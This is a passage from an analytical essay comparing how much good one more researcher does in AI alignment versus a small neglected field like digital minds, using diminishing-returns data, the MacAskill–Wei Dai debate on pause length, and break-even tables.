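| US economy, 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | Productivity rises by about 23% |
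| Corn, 1969–2009, on two measures | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | Yields rise by about 10–17% |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips had by far the mildest diminishing returns. It fell quickly because the field was growing quickly, and that growth was worthwhile because better chips were so valuable. Likewise, if each new alignment researcher achieves less than the last, that may only be because the field has grown fast, and alignment may still be the best place for the next person.

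Whether returns diminish also depends on the unit of progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* agreed that ideas are getting harder to find under the paper's form of equation, but asked why that form should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues partly accept the point, admitting that a more accurate title would refer to exponential growth getting harder to achieve. Chip research had strongly increasing returns if every extra transistor counts equally, rather than every doubling.

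Alignment progress is most naturally measured in percentage points of risk removed. Suppose each doubling of the number of researchers halves the risk of takeover, from 40% to 20% and then to 10%. The second doubling removes half as many percentage points as the first and takes twice as many new researchers, so each new researcher achieves a quarter as much. Under ordinary logarithmic returns, where every doubling removes the same number of percentage points, each would achieve half as much.

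Drug research is another discouraging precedent. According to Scannell, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. It then rose modestly, partly because companies turned to rarer diseases, so each new drug had fewer eligible patients. Counts of papers or solved test problems could similarly overstate progress in alignment.

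These histories make diminishing returns in alignment very likely, but they don't show how much a new recruit would add. Bloom and colleagues measured the average productivity of whole fields rather than the contribution of the last researcher to join, and there is no agreed measure of A for alignment or digital minds.

### MacAskill and Wei Dai on extra time

MacAskill and Wei Dai argued about the shape of returns in the comments under MacAskill's post, but they meant the returns to slowing AI down. MacAskill imagined an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software over a number of months. He thought the benefit of each extra month would fall at least as fast as it does under logarithmic returns. Under logarithmic returns, stretching six months to a year is worth as much as stretching ten years to twenty, and is much easier to achieve.

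His reasons were that most problem-solving works this way and that gains are limited, because a problem can't be more than completely solved. He also thought that even a short pause would stop people from being taken by surprise and could leave society better prepared for what came next.

Wei Dai replied that the original warning about overconfidence didn't depend on the shape of the curve, but named three large sources of convexity, which make extra time more valuable as a pause gets longer:

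- A near-best future may require solving several problems, all of them correctly.
- A long pause would give time for human intelligence enhancement, and each enhanced generation could speed up the work.
- Humanity might eventually understand enough to make a good decision about AI, and the last bit of progress before that point would be extremely valuable.

To illustrate the need to solve several problems, Wei Dai compared f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) with its fourth power. If x is the length of a pause in years, f is the chance of solving one problem and f⁴ is the chance of solving four independent ones.

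| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The second decade adds half as much as the first to the chance of solving one problem, but slightly more than the first to the chance of solving all four. Only later decades add less, so the curve for all four is S-shaped. On these figures, going from ten years to twenty improves the chance of solving all four about 28 times as much as going from six months to a year. MacAskill could still be right to prefer the short extension if it is more than 28 times as likely to happen.

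The argument only partly applies to research effort. A pause helps with all four problems at once, as it would with Dickens's eight, while a new researcher usually works on one. This is as true of alignment researchers as of anyone else, so it favours neither field. A researcher whose tools help with every problem would benefit from the convexity, but such work is rare.

Intelligence enhancement takes years, and extra researchers can't replace that time unless they work on enhancement itself. The threshold for good decisions applies better to researchers, since a small group might supply the argument that finally persuades a government, though nobody can tell beforehand who will. MacAskill's upper limit applies to research as much as to time. But even if short pauses capture the largest gains, as he expects, the first few researchers in a field may not, because they may have nobody to train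 them.

### One more researcher in a field of 600 or a field of 20

Suppose 600 people work on alignment and 20 work on a neglected problem such as digital minds. The alignment figure is close to McAleese's 2025 count, but the 20 and the other inputs below are illustrative. Assume at first that the two problems have the same value at stake and the same tractability, and that returns are logarithmic.

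The next person's contribution is proportional to 1/600 in alignment and 1/20 in the small field, so they do 30 times as much good in the small field if the two fields are equally valuable and tractable. Alignment is the better choice only if its value multiplied by its tractability is more than 30 times the small field's. The break-even point changes with the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Next person in alignment | Next person in the small field | Break-even advantage for alignment |
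|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Alignment has 1,200 people | 0.5 | 30 | 60 |
| Others would do half of the new alignment researcher's work | 0.5 | 30 | 60 |
| The small field can use only one newcomer in five | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| All three changes | 0.25 | 6 | 24 |

With all three changes, the small field still has an advantage of a factor of 24. If takeover has nine times as much at stake, as in MacAskill's earlier figures, that falls to 2.7. If the small field is also five times less tractable, alignment has the advantage by a factor of almost two. A fivefold difference in tractability is well within the range informed people could defend, so the arithmetic alone can't settle the choice.

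The figure of one newcomer in five can mean two things. If only a fifth of newcomers are suited to the work, each has a 20% chance of contributing and the calculation is correct. But if the field has one job for every five good applicants, a sixth applicant adds almost nothing, since somebody else would have filled the job. A person who can create new jobs adds far more than either estimate. The one-in-five figure doesn't apply to someone who already has an offer, whose contribution depends on who would otherwise get the job.

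Headcount is also only a stand-in for past effort. Suppose the alignment field has grown by 21% a year, and the small field is younger and has grown by 35%. The alignment field has then accumulated about 3,200 person-years of work and the small field 67, so the small field's advantage is a factor of 48 rather than 30. But by Cotton-Barratt's argument about deadlines, future work counts too. If both fields keep growing at those rates regardless of who joins now, the advantage falls to about 34 if AGI arrives in three years and 16 if it arrives in ten.

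S-shaped returns can reduce the small field's advantage much further. Suppose the small field follows the earlier curve, where 200 people solve half the problem, and alignment follows a curve where 1,200 people do. Alignment is then 20% solved and the small field 1% solved. The next person adds 0.098 percentage points in the small field and 0.053 in alignment, so the small field's advantage is only a factor of 1.8. If 50 people could solve half of the small field's problem, the factor would be 22. The advantage therefore depends heavily on how many people a new field needs before it works well, which nobody has measured for any transition problem.

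The definition of each problem can also bias the comparison. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* describes a trick called the "cause-stuffing pump". Suppose a project to vaccinate 100 people redefines its goal to include another 100,000 in a war zone whom it can't reach. The value at stake rises about a thousandfold. Someone who assumes tractability never varies by more than a factor of 100 will conclude that the project has become ten times better, although the money still vaccinates the same 100 people. Adding the fate of every digital mind in distant galaxies to a small field's goals can inflate its apparent value in the same way.

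Counting only people who call themselves digital minds researchers, while claiming all the benefits of good policy on digital minds, makes the field look more neglected than it is. A similar mistake is possible with alignment. The same article expresses doubt that any amount of technical alignment research could reduce the risk from rogue AI to almost nothing, so crediting alignment researchers with the whole value of preventing takeover exaggerates what an additional researcher can achieve.

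### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Now suppose each field has a single threshold problem that could take anywhere from 10 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, with every doubling equally likely, as in the earlier example. If researchers have already spent R years without success, the chance that the next researcher-year solves it is

1 / (R × ln(1,000,000 / R))

After 50 researcher-years, the next researcher-year has about a one in 500 chance of succeeding. After 5,000, the chance is about one in 26,000. The larger field has had 100 times as much work, but its next researcher-year is only about 53 times less likely to succeed.

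The gap is smaller than 100 because 5,000 years without a solution let people rule out the easy possibilities, which makes each remaining one more likely. The next doubling of effort has about a 13% chance of success in the larger field and 7% in the smaller one, but the larger field's doubling takes 100 times as much work.

The upper limit of a million years is a guess, but its exact value doesn't matter very much. Lowering it to 100,000 reduces the gap from 53 to 39, and raising it to 100 million increases the gap to 68. Other ways of representing ignorance give the small field a larger advantage. Open Philanthropy's estimate of the chance of developing AGI treated researcher-years as repeated trials and started from Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures, that rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success, which makes the gap about 96. Cotton-Barratt's alternative, a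 Pareto distribution, makes it exactly 100.

All these versions assume that the problem can be solved. Cotton-Barratt points out that tractability can fall sharply if a solution may be impossible. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone can work out which AI systems are conscious, the small field's advantage falls from 53 to about 5. A similar doubt about controlling superintelligence, which Colbourn holds, would instead weaken the case for alignment research.

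An extra researcher may also just bring a solution forward. In Cotton-Barratt's model, one more year of work brings it forward by one year divided by the number of people working on the problem when they solve it. That is about 15 hours in a field of 600 and 18 days in a field of 20. Getting the answer earlier is the whole benefit for most research, but for alignment and many transition problems, those hours or days matter mainly if AGI would otherwise have arrived before the solution.

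### Which assumptions favour which field

The table changes one assumption at a time from the starting case, in which the next person does 30 times as much good in the small field as in the large one. The two rows on problems of unknown difficulty start instead from a hundredfold gap in past effort.

| Assumption | Small field's advantage | Field that the assumption favours |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment has 1,200 people | 60 | Small field |
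| Others would do half of the new alignment researcher's work | 60 | Small field |
| Past effort counts, and the small field is younger | 48 | Small field |
| Past and future effort count, the small field grows faster, and AGI is ten years away | 16 | Alignment |
| The small field can use one newcomer in five | 6 | Alignment |
| The small field is five times less tractable | 6 | Alignment |
| Takeover has nine times as much at stake | 3.3 | Alignment |
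| S-shaped returns, with half the problem solved by 200 people in the small field and 1,200 in alignment | 1.8 | Alignment |
| Unknown difficulty, and both problems are solvable | 53, down from 100 | Alignment |
| Unknown difficulty, and the small field's problem has a 10% chance of being solvable | 5, down from 100 | Alignment |
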